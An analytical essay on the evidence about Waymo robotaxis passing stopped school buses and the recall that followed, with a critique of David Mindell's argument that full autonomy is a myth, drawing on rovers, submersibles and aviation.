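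In 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. It explained that its own follow-up often took several days and that most companies contacted it immediately after notable crashes anyway (NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*). Cruise contacted the agency the morning after its crash but gave an incomplete account, so the four extra days probably matter less than whether the written report is complete and public.

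### Waymo's cars and the school buses

When Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses, they did not hit anyone, so no one had to file a crash report. The evidence came from cameras on buses in Austin and from witnesses in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Its cars were already programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus now calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear the way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September.

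Koopman had asked whether the fault was old or new, and at least this part of it was new. That supports his advice to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then, but the miles driven before the software had this fault could not reveal it.

Waymo sent out a fix for robotaxis driving around stopped school buses between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, Austin's school district asked the company to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, and the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By 1 December the district had counted 20 violations that school year, and Atlanta's schools knew of six. Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after it finished updating them.

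The violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 23 by 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its investigation (Education Week (2026)). One of the new cases was the car that stopped correctly until a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. The agency said most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA's account is hard to reconcile with Austin's figures, since 20 of the 23 violations there had happened by 1 December. The agency may have counted a different set of incidents or received many more reports later.

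Whether Waymo's cars handle school buses better than human drivers is also unsettled. Waymo said after the November update that it believed they did (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Koopman roughly estimated that they had been perhaps ten times worse. Settling the question would require counting the stopped buses that the cars and human drivers each met, just as comparing crash counts requires mileage.

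Koopman also suggests a points system for fleets, like the one under which human drivers can lose their licences. The points would need scaling, because any large fleet would soon reach a limit designed for one person. Waymo's cars drive as far in a week as about 300 typical drivers do in a year. It would be more useful to count repeats of the same violation after a company has said it fixed the cause.

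### What one fix for the whole fleet can prove

Waymo stated in its recall report that 100% of its vehicles had the defect, and every car received new software within 12 days. Completing the recall proved that the software was installed, but not that it fixed the defect. In a recall for a faulty brake hose, by contrast, only some of the hoses may be defective, and a mechanic can inspect each replacement.

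The recall does not prove that Waymo has found every cause. The company linked 12 citations to the fault in its August release, so at least eight of the 20 violations that Austin had counted must have had another cause. Even if the remedy fully corrected that fault, cars could still have passed school buses for other reasons, such as the remote worker's mistake in January.

Updating every car also leaves Waymo without cars running the old software for comparison. If half the fleet kept that software, with safety drivers to catch its mistakes, Waymo could compare the two halves. During the November rollout, some cars had the fix and others did not. But at the earlier rate of about one citation every four days, the whole fleet would have received only about three in that time, too few for a comparison of the two groups to show much.

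Encounters without a violation after the fix are better evidence, though it takes many of them. If the cars meet 3,000 stopped buses without a violation, the true violation rate is probably below one in 1,000, by the same reasoning RAND used for deaths. But the August fault appeared only when a car calculated that it was blocking the bus. If that happens at one bus in 100, only 30 of those encounters test the fix, and the failure rate in that situation could still plausibly be nearly 10%.

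As with the closed freeway lanes, replaying recorded encounters through the old and new software would test the fix more directly. But it would not reveal a new fault elsewhere, and an update had caused this fault. JPL had a similar experience on Mars, where settings that fixed a brake problem later produced false alarms.

The cars have had no citations since March, which is the best public evidence that they have improved. Austin recorded three violations in the five or six school weeks between 1 December and 23 January. At that rate, it would have recorded about 11 more in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. Even at a third of that rate, the chance of recording none would be only about 3%. This assumes that the cameras kept working and that police kept issuing citations. It also assumes that Waymo did not keep its cars away from buses, because that would reduce the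 danger without showing that the software had improved.

None of that evidence existed in November 2025, when Waymo refused to pause. It had a plausible explanation of the fault and a fix that had passed the company's own tests, but almost no record of how the cars behaved after the fix. Pausing for a few hours on school days would have cost it some fares. In the meantime, it could have collected the missing evidence using cars with safety drivers, who could brake if the fix failed.

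## Do rovers and submersibles show that full autonomy is a myth?

Waymo uses safety drivers while it tests its cars and removes them once it judges the software ready. David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, thought companies should not aim to remove the person. His book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) draws on 25 years of work with deep-sea vehicles and on his studies of spaceflight and aviation. In MIT News' *Robots and us*, he calls full autonomy "a loser of an approach" in those fields and argues that cars should keep a human role too.

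### Three myths and a "perfect five"

In a talk at Google in October 2015, Mindell read out the three myths from his first chapter. The first is linear progress, the idea that technology moves from people working on site, to people working remotely, to robots working alone. The second is replacement, the idea that machines take over human jobs one for one. He thinks automation more often changes a job, and may make it harder.

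The third myth is full autonomy, the idea that a machine can work entirely on its own. Mindell accepts that machines act alone for certain periods, but he always finds a "wrapper of human control" around them, because somebody sends the machine out, sets its task and uses what it brings back.

Mindell's alternative to full autonomy is what he calls the "perfect five", after the midpoint of a ten-point scale from manual to fully automatic. He means a system whose user can move up and down the scale as the situation changes. His model is the Apollo Moon landings. Engineers at first imagined a computer with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home, but the final computer steadied the craft while Neil Armstrong steered it past a crater. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, Mindell adds that Soviet spacecraft were more automated than Apollo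 mainly because their computers were less advanced.

### The evidence from the sea and Mars

Mindell joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole in 1988 and worked on an ROV called Jason. It had almost no autonomy, and even the software that held its depth ran on a computer aboard the ship. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015) describes how the cable to the ship changed the way scientists worked. Alvin, a crewed submersible run by another Woods Hole group, held three people, but ten or twenty could join the operators in Jason's control room and discuss the pictures as they arrived. Goldberg, who reviewed Mindell's book favourably in *Nature*, retells how the oceanographer Robert Ballard noticed, during a 1977 dive at a sea-floor vent, that a colleague had turned his back on the window because the view was better on the television screen.

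Mindell and his colleagues expected autonomous undersea vehicles to replace crewed and remotely operated ones, but the three types grew more alike. Autonomous vehicles gained acoustic links to their ships, hybrids such as Nereus could run with or without a pilot, and engineers gave the crewed submersible Alvin software originally written for autonomous vehicles.

More autonomy also had drawbacks. James Kinsey, an engineer at the same laboratory, had planned to make AUVs follow faint traces in the water to hot springs by themselves. He came to doubt the idea because the software would depend on assumptions about places nobody had explored. The crew would also have trouble supervising the vehicle. If it suddenly turned southwest, they could not tell whether it was following a trail or had broken down.

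Later underwater missions mostly fit Mindell's account. Ran and Autosub3 worked for long periods without contact because ice made it impossible, but people still planned their missions and waited at the meeting point.

Mindell's account of the Mars rovers has held up less well. He said in a talk at Google that people on Earth controlled the rovers remotely and used their autonomous features only at certain times. Perseverance now does most of its own driving, and an AI model has chosen the waypoints for two drives. The software's share of the driving has grown considerably since Spirit and Opportunity. That looks much like the progress Mindell calls a myth, though people still decide which rocks are worth visiting.

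They can keep that decision because it is not urgent. Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for Spirit and Opportunity, said that a geologist on Mars could do in days what the rovers took years to do. Mindell's answer, given in The Space Review's *Our Robots, Ourselves*, is that nothing in geology requires quick reactions. This is a good defence of slow rovers, but it makes them a weaker model for cars, which have to react to pedestrians before a team could discuss what to do.

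### The forecasts for cars

Mindell expected fully autonomous vehicles to find niches in controlled places such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases. On ordinary roads, he thought software should reduce the driver's workload and might even let people text, but he rejected the idea of "sleeping in the trunk". He predicted that Google's fully driverless model would not be the most successful. He told Guarino, in *The Case for the Steering Wheel (and Against Truly Driverless Cars)*, that the market would settle this over the next ten years.

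Those ten years have passed, and he was wrong about the niches. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, carries paying passengers without a driver in about a dozen American cities, according to McDowell (2026). Whether the driverless model is the most successful depends on the measure. Supervised driving leads by distance, since Teslas with a supervising driver cover billions of miles a year and Waymo's cars cover roughly 200 million.

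The economist Robin Hanson, himself sceptical of rapid automation, complained in *Missing Engagement*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that he had found no thoughtful reply to Mindell in the 75 days after publication. His readers then offered several, including an objection to Mindell's claim that Google could succeed only by solving driving perfectly. The reader pointed out that a driverless car only has to be better than human drivers, who are far from perfect. That reader was right, because Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than people do, even though they have passed stopped school buses and driven into roadworks.

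Another reader on Overcoming Bias offered to bet Mindell, at two to one, that a Level 4 car would be produced at a rate of more than 10,000 a year before 2030. Waymo's November recall covered more than 4,400 cars, which the company had acquired over several years, so Waymo's scale would not yet have settled the bet.

In 2015, it was fair for Mindell to ask who had shown that a fully autonomous car was safer. Waymo has since answered that question for injuries on city streets, but not for deaths or freeways. Mindell was also right about one weakness. In a podcast interview quoted by one of Hanson's readers, he pointed out that people muddle through when a stop sign has fallen over or a traffic light isn't working, and that we know little about this side of driving because it doesn't appear in accident records. Ten years later, when traffic lights went dark in San Francisco, Waymo's cars waited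 in the road for instructions.

### Who does the work now

Waymo relies on remote staff, maps and maintenance, as Mindell would expect. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*, Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) found it ironic that engineers once defined autonomy as independence from infrastructure, while driverless cars depend on detailed maps, clearly painted lines and some remote monitoring. They also worried about the cost of that monitoring, because nobody knew how many cars one person could watch. Waymo has largely avoided this problem by having staff respond to requests instead of watching every car, which lets a small team serve the whole fleet.

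The size of that team supports only part of what Mindell says about replacement. *Hitting the Books* (Autor, Mindell and Reynolds, 2022) describes new jobs that driverless fleets create, including site supervisors and technicians who clean and calibrate sensors, so the machines do not replace drivers one for one. But 3,000 ordinary taxis on the road need 3,000 drivers, while Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty for a fleet of that size. Even counting cleaners and technicians, Waymo's total is probably much lower.

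Mindell often cites the Predator, a military drone. Its designers imagined it would need no ground station, but it ended up needing more than 150 people to operate. An air force may accept that much staffing for a new ability, such as watching one building all day, but a taxi company would save little by removing the driver if it needed even one remote worker per car.

Mindell's later forecasts have been more cautious. Leonard and colleagues expected driverless service to stay within limited regions and climates for at least a decade, and Autor and colleagues expected only limited use by 2030. Both forecasts still look sound, since Waymo accounts for roughly one in every 14,000 miles Americans drive. Leonard and colleagues also restate his 2015 position as the view that an immediate leap to full autonomy was a less meaningful problem than finding the best mix of human and machine, which is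 a much milder claim than predicting that the leap would fail.

In an interview recorded in May 2025 for the podcast Soonish (2025), Mindell said 15 years of work on driverless cars showed how slowly technology changes when it can kill people. His point about pace is reasonable, but it implies that driverless cars are possible.

### A person somewhere in the system

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "full autonomy". It can mean that people have no part in a machine's work, or only that nobody can step in when something goes wrong. Mindell is right that the first is a myth. He told Soonish that he once looked at the settings of an early driverless car and found about 1,200 numbers that people had chosen, such as how many metres from the next car counted as too close. The people who made those choices should answer for them. But they cannot step in when a child runs into the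 road, so a Waymo is fully autonomous in the second sense at that moment. Autosub3 was also fully autonomous in this sense when it hit the ice 55 kilometres from open water.

Mindell switches between these meanings. When Guarino suggested that telling a car to drive home might count as human involvement, Mindell did not object, and added that the passenger might also want to change the route. If choosing a destination is enough, every robotaxi fits his theory and no success by a driverless car could count against it, but the theory also gives no reason to keep a steering wheel. To justify a human role during the drive, he has to show that a person in the car makes the drive safer.

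He argues that designers who remove the driver assume they have understood the whole task in advance. The person in the car can see what is happening and may notice something the designers did not foresee. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo sped into closed freeway lanes in May, noticed the warnings and might have kept the car out if he had been able to take the wheel.

But a person can help only if they are paying attention. The Tesla that hit a parked patrol car in October had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, but its driver reportedly said he had been asleep. Mindell would allow drivers to text, but a driver who is texting would also have trouble noticing the unexpected.

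Google had met this problem before Mindell wrote his book. Leonard and colleagues report that a driver alone in a Google prototype slept for 27 minutes while it travelled at 60 mph on a freeway. The company gave up on having people supervise the software and set out to do without them. In a sympathetic 2016 review, *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Hathaway summarises Mindell's view that Google had avoided difficult but probably solvable problems of cooperation between people and machines, and taken on potentially insurmountable ones.

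So far, full autonomy looks more workable in cars than sharing control with a driver. Waymo runs driverless cars in a dozen cities, while companies that sell driver assistance still struggle to keep drivers attentive. In Mindell's defence, Leonard and colleagues note that Google never tried to develop new controls that would hold a driver's attention. A serious attempt might have worked better than the reminders and alarms that carmakers use now.

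### Where the lessons carry over

In Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017), Mindell says the history of technology does not predict the future but can reveal patterns that may be fundamental. In the pattern he sees, autonomous systems become less autonomous when they leave the laboratory. This pattern should recur in cars only if the conditions that produced it also exist there.

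| Machine | Time to deal with a hazard | Who could be hurt | People in charge | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | Days, once it has stopped | Nobody | A team for one rover | Lost driving time |
| ROV | Seconds, with live video | Nobody near the vehicle | A crew for one vehicle | Lost ship time |
| AUV under an ice shelf | Varies, with no outside help | Nobody | A crew for one vehicle | Possibly the vehicle |
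| Airliner | Seconds to minutes | Everyone aboard and people below | Usually two pilots on board | It cannot stop in the air |
| Robotaxi | Often a second or two | Passengers and bystanders | One remote worker for about 43 cars | Low on a quiet street, high on a freeway |

Mindell illustrated the difference in reaction time by telling the Google audience that he can fly his own plane long distances mostly with his hands folded, because little changes quickly, but drives with his shoulders tensed, because something could run out in front of him at any moment.

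Having more time to take over does not always help a pilot. Mindell discusses the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The automation handed control to the crew, whose manual skills had faded, and one pilot pulled back on the stick while another pushed forward. They had about four minutes, which a driver in fast traffic rarely has. Mindell thinks the aircraft could have held itself steady while the crew worked out what was wrong, and he wants engineers to design better handovers.

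In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who now studies self-driving cars, describes the same confusion over whether the person or the computer is in control. She says many people died in the 1980s and 1990s before aviation learned these lessons. Those lessons are at least as strong an argument against cars that share control with a driver as against driverless cars.

Aircraft also differ from cars in what happens when the automation fails, because a car can often stop and an airliner in flight cannot. One of Hanson's readers argued that airliners keep pilots because the automation has no safe way to fail, and doubted that cars could completely overcome the same problem. Another reader pointed out that removing the pilot would not make a flight much cheaper, but that driverless cars would be enormously valuable to people who cannot drive. These differences help explain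 why airlines kept their pilots after computers could land planes. Mindell told Soonish that passengers are a long way from flying in an airliner with no pilot, and the differences make that forecast more convincing than his forecast for cars.

There are far more cars than rovers or submersibles, which both helps and hurts the case for full autonomy. Mindell warned that even minute flaws, multiplied across all the cars in a country, would cause thousands of deaths. But human drivers' flaws multiply in the same way and already kill more than 30,000 people a year on American roads. A large fleet also produces evidence that no submersible or rover team could collect, but a robotaxi company cannot have engineers review every drive before the next one begins, as JPL does with its rovers.

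Mindell's experience applies best to the people around the machine. He helped design an autonomous helicopter to bring supplies to US marines. Marines who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan told his team that they would be terrified to have a ten-ton aircraft coming at them at 100 knots. The team therefore gave the marine on the ground a few simple commands, such as to abort, circle or choose another landing place. Marines had to be able to use the system after 15 minutes of training. Police officers and firefighters need something similar when a robotaxi blocks their way, because a telephone hotline can fail, as one did for a 911 dispatcher during the San Francisco power cut.
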